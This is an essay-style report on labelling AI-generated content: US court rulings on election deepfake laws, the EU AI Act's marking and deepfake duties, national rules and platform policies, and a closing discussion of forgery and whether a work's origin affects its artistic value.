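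The preference for voluntary records rests on an argument about what happens when a mark is removed. People may rely on harmful content and suffer for it if someone removes its warning, whereas ITIF expects little harm from removing an honest photograph's record of origin. This is a good reason to build trust around authenticated material, but ITIF understates the harm to honest people who have no record to show. A bystander who films a police beating on an old phone could have a harder time being believed.

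The report is more convincing against labeling everything than against any labeling. It shows repeatedly that labels miss some deception, but a rule can be worth having even if it solves only part of the problem. In the invented feed, origin labels would still put a notice on 20 misleading items.

Academic writers agree with the central point but usually draw a milder conclusion from it. Wittenberg and colleagues think a platform can pursue both goals. Fisher would moderate harmful posts the same way whatever their origin, but she still wants labels on synthetic content. Chomanski and Lauwaert come closest to ITIF because they oppose laws requiring labels on political AI content.

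### Harms that a label leaves in place

Suppose a pupil uses an app to turn a classmate's holiday picture into a nude image and sends it round the school. A prominent "AI-generated" caption would be accurate and would keep anyone from mistaking the image for a real photograph, but the classmate would still be humiliated. ITIF similarly argues that deepfakes made to embarrass or harass someone can achieve their purpose even when a watermark has alerted most viewers that they are fake.

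The natural remedy for sexual images shared without consent is to prohibit and remove them. The US Take It Down Act prohibits publishing such images whether they are authentic or computer-generated, and it requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, according to *AI meets the gavel*, a review of AI litigation by the law firm White & Case. ITIF likewise recommends revenge-porn laws that cover fakes.

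Minnesota has gone further and regulated the tools. Its law against "nudification", the use of AI to make sexual images of real people, passed by 197 votes to 1 and took effect on 1 August 2026. The EU has also banned such apps. The AI company xAI, which makes the Grok image generator, sued to block the Minnesota law and lost two early rulings. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that the judge found in September that the balance of harms strongly favoured the state, and that xAI had weakened its claim of urgency by waiting almost three months to sue. Neither reason settles whether the law violates the constitutional right to free speech. The office also cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after the launch of a new editing feature, including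 about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

That estimate complicates the claim that rules should ignore the tool. A law against publishing intimate images can treat real photographs and fakes alike, because both humiliate the person shown. But a law meant to stop people from making fakes has to name the software, because it lets an ordinary user make thousands of them. Harm justifies both laws, and in the second case it also gives lawmakers a reason to single out AI.

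### When the deception is about origin

Supporters of an origin trigger have a good reply to all this, at least for pictures that look like photographs. Suppose two newspapers print identical pictures of a flooded street, with the same place and date in the caption, but a photographer took one and an image generator produced the other. Only the photograph is evidence that the water reached the shop doors. Readers of the newspaper that printed the generated picture wrongly believe that a camera was there.

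Viewers who take the generated picture for a photograph are mistaken even if the street did flood up to the doors that day. The picture gives them true beliefs about the flood but a false belief about the evidence for it. They would have believed it just as readily if the generator had drawn the water a metre higher. This matters because, as Fisher points out, people trust things that look like recordings, and the picture persuades them by looking like a recording when it isn't one.

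So a deception trigger sometimes can't work without facts about origin. To decide which newspaper has misled its readers, someone has to find out which picture came from a camera. The same is true of one of ITIF's own examples. Lisinska and Castro mention students who hand in AI-written essays as their own, and see no reason to treat them differently from other cheats. That may be fair, but every sentence in the essay could be accurate, in which case the student deceives the teacher only about who wrote it.

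California put a version of this idea into election law. AB 2839, passed in 2024, defined "materially deceptive" media partly by whether a reasonable person would wrongly take it for "an authentic record", a definition at issue in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Minnesota's election law, which is separate from its nudification ban, defines a deep fake by whether a reasonable person would believe that someone said or did something they did not. The two definitions can give different results for a generated picture of a candidate at a rally she really attended. People could mistake the picture for an authentic record, but they would be right that she attended. California's ban still would not have applied, because the law also required that the content show a candidate doing or saying something that never happened.

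The reply supports disclosure only for material that passes as a recording or carries a claim about who made it, so it gives no reason to label the diagram. It applies equally to Fisher's skilled forger, so it isn't strictly about AI. It does show that origin can matter as evidence even when it doesn't trigger disclosure. A law could require visible notices only on misleading content and still require AI companies to put hidden marks in everything their systems generate, so that fact-checkers can test a suspicious picture. ITIF's voluntary records would help less with fakes, because people with something to hide would not attach them.

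### What each trigger asks of free speech

The two triggers raise different free speech problems. To apply a deception trigger, someone has to decide what is true or what a reasonable viewer would believe, and in politics that often means deciding during an election campaign. An origin trigger avoids that judgment because whether a model generated a picture is a nonpartisan factual question. But it forces people to say something about their own work that they might prefer to leave out, and American law treats compelled speech as a serious restriction in its own right.

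The United States is the most useful test case because many states have legislated and many people have sued. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with laws on AI-generated election content. Some prohibit deceptive content outright, while others require disclaimers, usually only in the 90 days before an election. Many of these laws consider both how content was made and whether it misleads. Hawaii's, for example, covered an advertisement only if it showed someone doing something they had not done, would convince a reasonable viewer, and was made with certain digital technologies.

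The best-known litigation began with a video that Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, posted in July 2024. In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without saying it was one. On 17 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed AB 2839 and a companion law on platforms, AB 2655, and Kohls sued the same day.

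Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and held it unconstitutional in August 2025. Because the law regulated election speech based on its content, he applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US constitutional law. The state had to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest, citing New Hampshire robocalls that imitated President Biden and urged people not to vote, but he found that the law did not use the least restrictive means.

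AB 2839's treatment of deception was part of the problem. The law penalised fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, which Mendez treated as viewpoint discrimination. US law punishes some lies, such as fraud and defamation, but generally requires proof of real harm. AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely", and it let almost anyone who received the content sue. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that even deliberate falsehoods can have constitutional protection.

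Mendez also suggested narrower options. California could confine its ban to lies that actually cause voter intimidation or interference, or to checkable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote. It could allow only candidates who had been harmed to sue. It could also rely on counter-speech, including X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to misleading posts.

Allowing satire with a disclaimer did not save AB 2839. The law required a notice that the content had been manipulated, in letters so large that the notice would have filled the screen in many videos. Mendez held that this requirement was compelled speech, and that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". California argued that the satirists had nothing to fear because nobody would take their work for an authentic record, but it had earlier said that a voter might well think the Harris video was real.

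The ruling therefore goes against both triggers when the state applies them to political satire, but it leaves platforms more room to act. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from restriction by governments, not by platforms, so X may attach a correction to a misleading post that California may not penalise. In effect, Mendez prefers a deception trigger applied by private companies, which returns the power to judge content to the few firms that, as Leibowicz suggests, lawmakers had been reluctant to trust with it.

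### Where the election cases stand

Mendez had struck down AB 2655, which required platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, earlier that August. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reported that the decision relied on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025. The challengers filed a brief defending the ruling on AB 2655 in March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page that Kohls's lawyers have since updated. The appeals court does not appear to have decided the case yet.

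Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the decision at length. The law banned people from recklessly distributing materially deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing votes, unless the media carried a disclaimer. Park held that the state could rely on counter-speech and voter education instead. The state's own expert agreed that education would help and objected mainly that it would cost more. Park was also concerned that, because the law depended on a risk of harm, an agency would have to rely on its own "value judgments and biases" to decide whom to pursue.

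In Montana, a political committee altered photographs of candidates on its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. In April 2026 one candidate complained under the state's deepfake law, two others did the same, and the Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, opened an investigation. By the time a court heard the committee's challenge in August, Gallus had concluded that the flyers were satire and needed no disclaimer, as KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* reported. He may well have been right, but the committee had spent about four months not knowing whether an official would find its flyers deceptive.

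On 16 September, Judge Susan Watters blocked the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough to pass strict scrutiny. Her order left them free to run their planned advertisements for the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*), but the state can still enforce the law against everyone else.

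Minnesota's election law is still in force, but the courts have not decided whether it is constitutional. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the region ruled on a challenge by Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's post of the Harris video. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), the judges held that Kohls could not sue because a video labelled as parody was not a deep fake under the statute. Franson could sue because a reasonable person might have believed the unlabelled copy she shared, but the court denied her a preliminary injunction because she had waited 16 months to seek one. The law therefore arguably applied to the footage only when it was shared without the parody label, which is how a deception trigger should work.

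Their lawyers read the statute differently, arguing that it applies based only on how realistic a video is and has no exception for disclaimers, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. On that reading, an observable property would trigger the law, and a label would protect nobody from liability. The full appeals court declined to rehear the case. X has brought its own challenge. In December 2025 a judge rejected its claim that Section 230 overrides the law but did not address free speech, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

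These rulings complicate ITIF's proposal that campaigns disclose deceptive media however they made it. Extending a law beyond AI answers the objection, raised by the challengers' expert in Hawaii, that written lies spread just as easily. But it also brings more speech under the law, and breadth was one of the main reasons California's AB 2839 failed. ITIF's proposal is narrower than AB 2839 in that it binds only campaigns that act knowingly. It is also less one-sided, because it covers fakes that flatter a candidate if they could mislead voters. For both reasons it would probably stand a better chance in court, although it would still compel political speech.

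Laws on intimate images may be easier to defend. A speaker on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought this was probably true of Minnesota's nudification ban compared with California's election law, because the California law covered protected political speech.

### Compelled disclosure by companies

Courts have been more receptive to disclosure laws that apply to businesses. California requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and a federal court refused to block that law while a challenge proceeds. White & Case explains that the court thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which receives less protection than political speech, and that a state may require purely factual, uncontroversial information if it has a good enough reason. A federal court in New York took a similar approach in dismissing a challenge to a law that requires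 businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has set a personalised price.

Neither law concerns labels on content, so they are only indirect evidence about an origin trigger, but they suggest that who the speaker is matters a great deal. A duty on AI companies to mark what their products generate looks more like the training-data law than like a disclaimer on a satirist's video. A duty on a film studio or a novelist would be harder to classify, because the work is both a product and an expression. The Vermont milk case is also a warning, because a label on an ordinary commercial product failed there when the state could cite only its citizens' wish to know. The California training-data ruling is under appeal, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the appeals court to uphold it against xAI.

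## How current laws and platform rules mix the two

On a third view, lawmakers don't have to pick one trigger for everything, because disclosure does several jobs and each suits a different trigger. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026), a research summary prepared for an expert group that advises the EU on labelling, starts with the purpose of a label. According to the summary, a simple notice can be enough if the aim is only to tell people that AI was involved, provided they see it. Readers who have to judge a news story need more information, such as what the AI did and which editorial standards apply. People who want some control over their feeds also need tools, such as a filter for AI content.

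The EU has written an elaborate version of this view into law. Article 50 of its AI Act sets out several duties, each with a different trigger. Providers must put hidden marks on most AI output, and deployers must put visible labels on deepfakes and some AI-written text, with a lighter duty for art and satire.

All these duties now apply. They took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave providers extra time to mark the output of systems already on the market. That extension ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. It did not cover other duties, such as labelling deepfakes, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever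 is higher. Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before 2 August, but anyone who now publishes AI text from before then may have to label it.

### Hidden marks on AI output

Article 50(2) bases its marking duty almost entirely on how content was made. Any company that provides a system for generating or altering text, images, audio or video must make sure that software can recognise the output as AI-made, whatever it shows. The teacher's water-cycle diagram therefore carries a mark, just like the fake picture of protesters at the Eiffel Tower. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) stress that the duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, so providers should not use marks to collect information about the people behind it.

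Concern about deception still limits the duty. The European Commission reasons that marks exist to protect people from deception and manipulation, so it exempts content that people will not see or rely on. Source code, single words, image captions, messages between machines and intermediate material in a film studio's workflow need no mark. Strictly technical documents that stay inside a company, such as engineering designs, may also go unmarked.

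Light editing is exempt too. The European Commission lists spellchecking, translation, cropping, noise reduction and blurring faces as changes that need no mark. Providers must mark a summary, a paraphrase that alters a text's style and structure, a replaced face, or speech synthesised in a particular person's voice. The test is whether a change affects the content's meaning, style or intent. Applying it takes judgement, so even the simplest of the EU's duties requires more than establishing whether AI was used.

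Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published the final version in June 2026. Signatories normally use two marks, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all the law's requirements. Plain text can't carry metadata, so text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) gets only a watermark.

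### Visible labels for deepfakes

The EU duty to label deepfakes depends on both how content was made and whether it misleads. AI must have generated or altered the image, audio or video, and the result must resemble existing people, places or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly. A realistic picture of an invented person can count because such a person could plausibly exist, but an AI image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

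A deployer's good intentions make no difference. The European Commission thinks a false impression may be enough even if it affects only part of the expected audience, such as children or older people. A deployer who shows a video only to subscribers doesn't have to consider how it would appear to other people if it leaked.

According to the European Commission, "authentic" in the phrase "authentic or truthful" concerns whether content is what it claims to be, including how it was made, while "truthful" concerns whether it shows the facts correctly. On this reading, of the two newspapers with identical pictures of a flooded street, the one that used an image generator would have to label its picture even if the street, date and water level were right. Similarly, in one of the Commission's examples, a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the company's results, and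 the video counts as a deepfake whether or not the results are real.

Article 50's labeling requirement also depends on the use of AI, so it excludes some equally misleading content. The European Commission treats an AI image in an advertisement as a deepfake if it makes the product look better than it does in real life. If a photographer achieved the same effect with studio lighting and conventional retouching, Article 50 would not require a label. EU consumer law prohibits misleading advertisements made with either method.

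### AI text and who takes responsibility for it

The disclosure rule for text doesn't depend on whether the text misleads anyone. Deployers must disclose AI-generated or AI-altered text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, which the European Commission takes to include politics, public health, security, the environment and consumer safety. An AI-generated storm warning on a weather service's social media page needs a label even if the forecast is accurate. An AI-generated fantasy novel doesn't need one, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

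Publishers can avoid the label if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's standard, reviewers need relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or approving an article at a glance is not enough, and the exemption lapses if AI substantially rewrites the text after the editor signs off. The public should also be able to find the responsible person or organisation easily.

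This resembles Fisher's exemption for text that a person adopts as their own, but is stricter because somebody has to check the facts. However, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether anyone did. Signatories to the European Commission's code are expected to give an overview of their review arrangements but do not have to document each review.

The exemption does little for readers who care about human authorship, because a newspaper could have AI draft every article, check each one properly and publish them all without a label. In practice, a label on a news article should mean that AI wrote it and nobody took responsibility for checking it. The lack of responsibility is probably more useful for readers to know about, but the label discloses only the use of AI.

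### Art and satire

Deployers still have to disclose deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission's code allows a notice in a film's credits, in an exhibition leaflet or on a disc's packaging. These notices are much less intrusive than the large disclaimer that California's AB 2839 required.

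The lighter treatment applies only if the audience can tell what sort of work it is. The European Commission says a deepfake that both informs and entertains needs the ordinary label, because its informative purpose takes precedence. The Harris parody, which Musk shared without its label, shows how hard that distinction can be to make.

When applied to art, the deepfake duty also comes closer to addressing concerns about authorship. The European Commission counts digital replicas of dead actors in films as deepfakes, along with AI music that resembles an existing artist's individual style. Fans of that artist would therefore get some of the information that Noti-Victor wants them to have. It is less clear whether AI music that imitates no particular artist would need a notice.

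### "AI generated" and "AI modified"

Deployers may use an official EU icon, which comes in three versions from the European Commission. One reads "AI GENERATED", for content made entirely by AI, and another reads "AI MODIFIED", for content that AI has partly changed. The third reads only "AI", and deployers can add their own wording to it. In tests across several EU countries, people noticed and understood the versions with an explicit word significantly better than those without one. The word is still optional, because the code requires only that signatories show the letters "AI" or a local-language equivalent.

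Under the European Commission's code, these labels are meant to tell people about the role of AI, not whether the content is trustworthy. So a label triggered partly by deception shows only origin, and the Eiffel Tower fake would carry the same "AI GENERATED" icon as a chief executive's accurate message to staff.

Adding "MODIFIED" addresses a common criticism of the generic "AI-generated" label. Helberger and colleagues report that the generic label can mislead because people often assume it means AI made the whole thing. But "MODIFIED" covers a wide range of changes. A portrait with a new background and a speech with a replaced face could carry the same icon, if both counted as deepfakes, and viewers couldn't tell from the icon alone whether the change mattered. The code encourages deployers to add a second layer, such as a short note that opens when someone taps the icon and says that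 AI altered a face.

### The posts that Article 50 misses

Article 50 does not require people to label deepfakes they make and share in a personal capacity, which is where many would most expect it to apply. The AI Act's definition of deployers excludes individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the European Commission says this exclusion covers sharing such deepfakes on social media. If a private individual made and posted the Eiffel Tower image, nobody had a duty under the Act to label it, and the provider's hidden mark was the only disclosure the Act could require. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts would count as a professional.

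Platforms that only host what others upload are not deployers either. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act doesn't require it. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code also encourages AI providers to offer a button that lets users add a visible label.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), partly fills the gap. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks from their services. Article 35(1)(k) lists one possible measure, which is to prominently mark generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. This is almost the definition of a deepfake, but it doesn't mention AI. The European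 Commission confirms that the provision covers such content whatever tool somebody used, so it would also apply to the work of Fisher's skilled forger with photo-editing software.

Article 35(1)(k) is therefore the closest EU law comes to requiring labels because content is deceptive. But it is one of a list of measures platforms choose from, so they don't have to label each deceptive post. It also covers only generated or manipulated content, so it probably doesn't apply to the photograph of the Lahore fire, which was genuine and unaltered; only its caption was false. Platforms would have to deal with that photograph as part of their wider duty to reduce risks such as disinformation.

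| Picture | Hidden mark under the AI Act? | Visible label under the AI Act? | Marking under DSA Article 35(1)(k)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI image of protesters at the Eiffel Tower | Yes | Only if made for professional purposes | Yes, if a large platform adopts the measure |
| Photograph of the Lahore fire with a false 9/11 caption | No | No | Probably not |
| Accurate AI-drawn diagram of the water cycle | Yes | No | No |
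| Flood photograph with a true caption | No | No | No |

### How often platforms report labelling

The DSA also requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions, and platforms send these explanations to a public database. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Marie-Therese Sekwenz of TU Delft examined the entries filed under "Synthetic Media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Of about 153 million entries, 129.79 million reported removing content and 19.08 million reported showing it to fewer people. Only about 1.42 million reported labeling it, roughly one for every 91 removals.

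These figures do not show that platforms label less than 1% of synthetic media. Sekwenz warns that the database counts statements, not unique posts, and that an entry under "Synthetic Media" doesn't mean a platform acted because the content was synthetic. An AI-generated scam advertisement, for example, could be listed because it was a scam. Platforms also seem likely to attach many labels without reporting them, since the database records restrictions and a neutral "AI" notice restricts nothing. Facebook and Instagram filed about 98% of the entries, so the figures mostly describe their owner, Meta. The figures also predate Article 50.

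The data suggest that when platforms restrict synthetic content, they rely mainly on removal rather than disclosure. About 98% of the entries came from platforms acting on their own initiative, and very few came from notices by users and approved flaggers. Sekwenz therefore questions how useful the user tools for reporting synthetic content are. People may not recognise it, and some may make false accusations on purpose.

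### A ban where a label would not help

The EU has replaced disclosure with prohibition for sexual fakes of real people. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for failing to mark content.

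Under the conditions Jarovsky quotes, a provider breaks the ban if making such images is the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if its maker never intended this use. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

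The law applies when consent is lacking, whether or not viewers know that the picture is fake. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, said in the Parliament's notice *AI Act* that these apps affect real people, overwhelmingly women, "with the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying them". The law covers only AI systems, though, for the same practical reason as Minnesota's ban.

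### Beauty filters, subtitles and backgrounds

Most everyday uses of AI fall between cropping a photograph and inventing an event. Sekwenz argues that disclosure should depend on whether AI materially changes a represented person, event, statement or piece of evidence. The EU rules come close to that standard but can treat the same edit differently in different settings.

A beauty filter that smooths the skin a little is usually harmless. The European Commission exempts minor cosmetic edits from marking and says that cosmetic enhancement may be too minor to make something a deepfake. But providers must mark images in which AI has substantially modified a face, changed the shape of a body or altered a person's skin colour. A teenager who posts a selfie with a mild filter does not have to label it. If an advertiser used the same filter on a model's face to sell skin cream, the picture would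 arguably be a deepfake, because viewers could get a false idea of what the cream does.

The European Commission exempts transcriptions and translations from hidden marks, but AI subtitles may still need a visible label because they are published text. Suppose a news site adds AI-translated subtitles to a foreign minister's speech and nobody checks them. The Commission's examples of text that needs no label include a human-reviewed, AI-supported translation of an article, which implies that an unreviewed one would need a label. On that reasoning, the subtitles would need one too. Because the label would depend on whether anyone had reviewed the subtitles, a correct translation would carry it as well as one that reversed the minister's meaning.

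An edited background is the hardest of the three cases because its effect depends so much on what the picture is for. The European Commission says that removing a passer-by, or replacing a background for clearly aesthetic reasons, may be too minor to create a deepfake. A car advertisement can show a real car in an AI-generated landscape, provided the picture doesn't mislead people about the car. Substantial changes to the background of a news photograph don't get the same leeway. The tool that harmlessly removes strangers from a family's holiday picture could also mislead people by removing the police from a picture of a protest.

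The EU has a good reason to require marks from software makers, who can't know which of these pictures a user is editing, and labels from deployers, who know where a picture will appear and what it is supposed to show. But this division also means small publishers have to make difficult judgements that a uniform rule would spare them.

### Different triggers in other countries

China has moved furthest towards disclosure based on origin. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the only country with nationwide rules that strictly require labels on AI-generated content of every type in any public online space. These rules, the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content, took effect in September 2025 and apply to platforms and users as well as AI companies. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden marks, and users must declare AI content when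 they post it. The rules therefore cover a private individual who posts a fake picture of a riot, but also a teacher who shares an AI-generated diagram.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, also bases disclosure on how content was made, but it relies mainly on hidden marks. It applies to companies whose image, audio or video generators have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in the output, let users add a visible one and offer a free detection tool. The Act doesn't cover text, and its requirements apply whether or not the content misleads anyone.

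South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU model. Companies that offer generative AI must disclose that its output is AI-generated, and the duty is stronger when sounds, images or video are hard to distinguish from reality. The Act treats artistic works more flexibly, as EU law does.

India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information". The definition applies to audio and visual content that someone has created or altered with a computer so that it appears real and shows a person or event in a way that people are likely to take as genuine. It can therefore cover conventional photo editing as well as AI, but it excludes routine editing in good faith that doesn't distort the meaning. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their posts contain such content and take steps to verify the answers.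 The definition depends more on whether content looks real than on whether AI was used, though a genuine photograph with a false caption would fall outside it.

A much narrower New York law, signed in December 2025, requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose "synthetic performers", meaning computer-made people who seem to be human performers but are not recognisable as any real performer. An advertisement may need the notice even if it describes the product accurately. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the law, which serves what Kysar would call a preference for a process, but only in one industry and for one kind of job.

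### What platforms ask of their users

Platforms set many of the rules that people encounter when they post. Gao and colleagues collected policies from 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-generated content. The rest relied on their ordinary rules. Most platforms focused on removing AI content that broke existing rules and on disclosing AI content. Only a smaller group, mainly sites for creative work and sharing knowledge, addressed questions such as who owns AI content and whether people may earn money from it.

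YouTube's and TikTok's disclosure rules depend mainly on whether content looks realistic. Since March 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose altered or synthetic content that viewers could mistake for a real person, place or event. The policy covers generative AI and other methods of altering video. When YouTube introduced the rule, it exempted beauty filters, automatic captions and blurred backgrounds, which are common versions of the three hard cases. TikTok asks users to label AI content that contains realistic images, audio or video.

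Some sites for artists and writers base their rules on how a work was made, whether or not it misleads. DeviantArt, an online art community, has required members to say when they used AI tools to create an image, even if it looks unrealistic. Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, introduced a similar declaration in 2022 and lets people filter out AI works. Nobody is likely to mistake an AI-generated dragon for a real one, but visitors to these sites may have come to see what other people can draw. In 2024 Medium, a publishing platform, went beyond disclosure and stopped letting authors put AI-generated writing behind its paywall, where they could earn money from readers, even if they disclosed the AI use.

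These policies fit the third position well. A video site is concerned with false evidence and an art community with who did the work, so it makes sense for them to ask for different information. General platforms have a harder task because family photographs, news, art and advertising all appear in one feed.

Meta's experience in 2024 shows how easily a platform can base a rule on the wrong test. In February its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, considered a clip edited to make President Biden appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta had left the clip up because its manipulated media policy covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said. The Board agreed that the clip did not break the policy, but criticised the policy for focusing on how content was made instead of the harm it could do.

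In April Meta announced a broader approach, under which it would put "Made with AI" on images, audio and video when it detected standard industry marks or when users declared AI use. It could add a more prominent label to altered content that posed a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. The ordinary label soon annoyed photographers, who found it on real photographs they had only retouched. Editing software had recorded the use of an AI tool in the file, and Meta's system had read that record correctly, but the label was still misleading because people took "Made with AI" to mean that no camera had been involved.

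Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" in July 2024. In September it moved the label into a menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on content that AI had generated. This addressed photographers' complaints about labels on lightly edited photos, but made the label less useful against deception. A fully generated picture of an imaginary castle would carry a visible label, while a news photograph with an AI-inserted weapon would have its label in the menu, unless Meta judged the risk serious enough for a more prominent one.

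## Does a work's origin affect its artistic value?

DeviantArt asks its members to declare AI use even on a picture of a dragon that nobody would mistake for a photograph. The declaration can't be meant to prevent false beliefs about the world, so its purpose must have something to do with art. Fisher suggested that readers would appreciate Jane Austen's *Emma* less if AI had written it, and Noti-Victor treats art as an exchange between people. Both assume that a work's origin affects how good it is, or at least what an audience can get out of it, but many critics and philosophers disagree.

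Philosophers debated this question long before AI could generate images, usually using forgery as the test case. In the simplest version, a forger copies a Rembrandt so exactly that nobody can tell the two paintings apart by looking. They differ only in provenance, so if the Rembrandt is still the better work, provenance can affect artistic value.

The answer may depend on the kind of value people have in mind. "Aesthetic value" usually means what a work offers to someone looking at or listening to it, such as beauty or tension. "Artistic value" is broader and can include originality, skill and influence on later art. A philosopher can therefore hold that a copy of a Rembrandt is just as beautiful as the original but a lesser artistic achievement.

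### The case for appearance alone

Han van Meegeren, the forger whom philosophers discuss most, painted new "Vermeers" rather than copying existing pictures. The philosopher Dutton recounts in *Artistic Crimes* that van Meegeren, a Dutch painter, resented the critics who had failed to recognise his talent. He planned to paint a "Vermeer" and reveal the truth once they had praised it. In 1937 a Rotterdam museum unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, and a respected authority on Dutch painting called it Vermeer's masterpiece. The fake made so much money that van Meegeren kept quiet and painted more. One of his pictures ended up in Hermann Göring's collection, and he confessed only when the Dutch authorities accused him, after the Second World War, of selling a national treasure to the enemy.

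In a 1965 article, "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?", Alfred Lessing asked why discovering that a painting is a forgery should change anyone's opinion of it, since the canvas looks the same afterwards. He argued that this knowledge, like knowing the painter's age or the original price, may be interesting but has no bearing on the picture's aesthetic merit. According to Dutton, the writer Arthur Koestler thought that anyone who prefers a poor original to a better forgery is at best confused and at worst a snob.

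Lessing still faulted van Meegeren's picture for its lack of originality. Vermeer developed his way of painting in seventeenth-century Delft, and van Meegeren could only imitate it almost three centuries later. Lessing considered this an art-historical failing that did not make the picture less beautiful.

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued in *Aesthetics* (1958) that two objects cannot differ in aesthetic value unless they differ in some quality that people can observe. He and the critic W. K. Wimsatt had already made a related argument about literature in "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), which claimed that an author's intention is not a standard for judging a poem. If the poet succeeded, readers can see it in the poem itself, and if not, a letter or diary explaining the plan can't repair the poem. Readers can accept this argument and still care who wrote a poem, but it implies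 that a poem by a language model should be judged by its words.

*Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* reduces the case for judging art by appearance alone to two premises. A feature matters aesthetically only if it affects people's experience of the work, and it can affect their experience only if they can tell works that have it from works that don't. If both are true, a perfect copy must be exactly as good aesthetically as its original, because nobody can tell them apart.

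People value some things in art that they can't detect by looking. Whether a painting was ground-breaking depends on what other painters had already done, so a later copy can look identical without being ground-breaking. If aesthetic value depends only on what a viewer can see, then originality has no aesthetic importance. Lessing accepts this because he treats originality as a matter of art history. His dispute with people who prize originality is therefore partly about what to call it, since both sides agree that van Meegeren's picture lacks something that a real Vermeer has.

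### Learning to see the difference

Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that two pictures can differ aesthetically for a viewer who can't yet tell them apart. A museum visitor might know from laboratory tests which picture is the Rembrandt but see no difference between them. For Goodman, the test result is evidence that there may be a difference to find, so the visitor looks at each picture more closely and compares it with other things. This is also practice for seeing the difference later.

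The van Meegeren affair supports him. While experts took the fakes for Vermeers, the fakes shaped their idea of what a Vermeer looks like, so each one made the next more plausible. Dutton notes that the *Emmaus* already contained van Meegeren's own habits, most obviously in the faces, and that some of the later fakes were terrible as Vermeers. Once people knew which pictures were fakes, even amateurs could see the difference.

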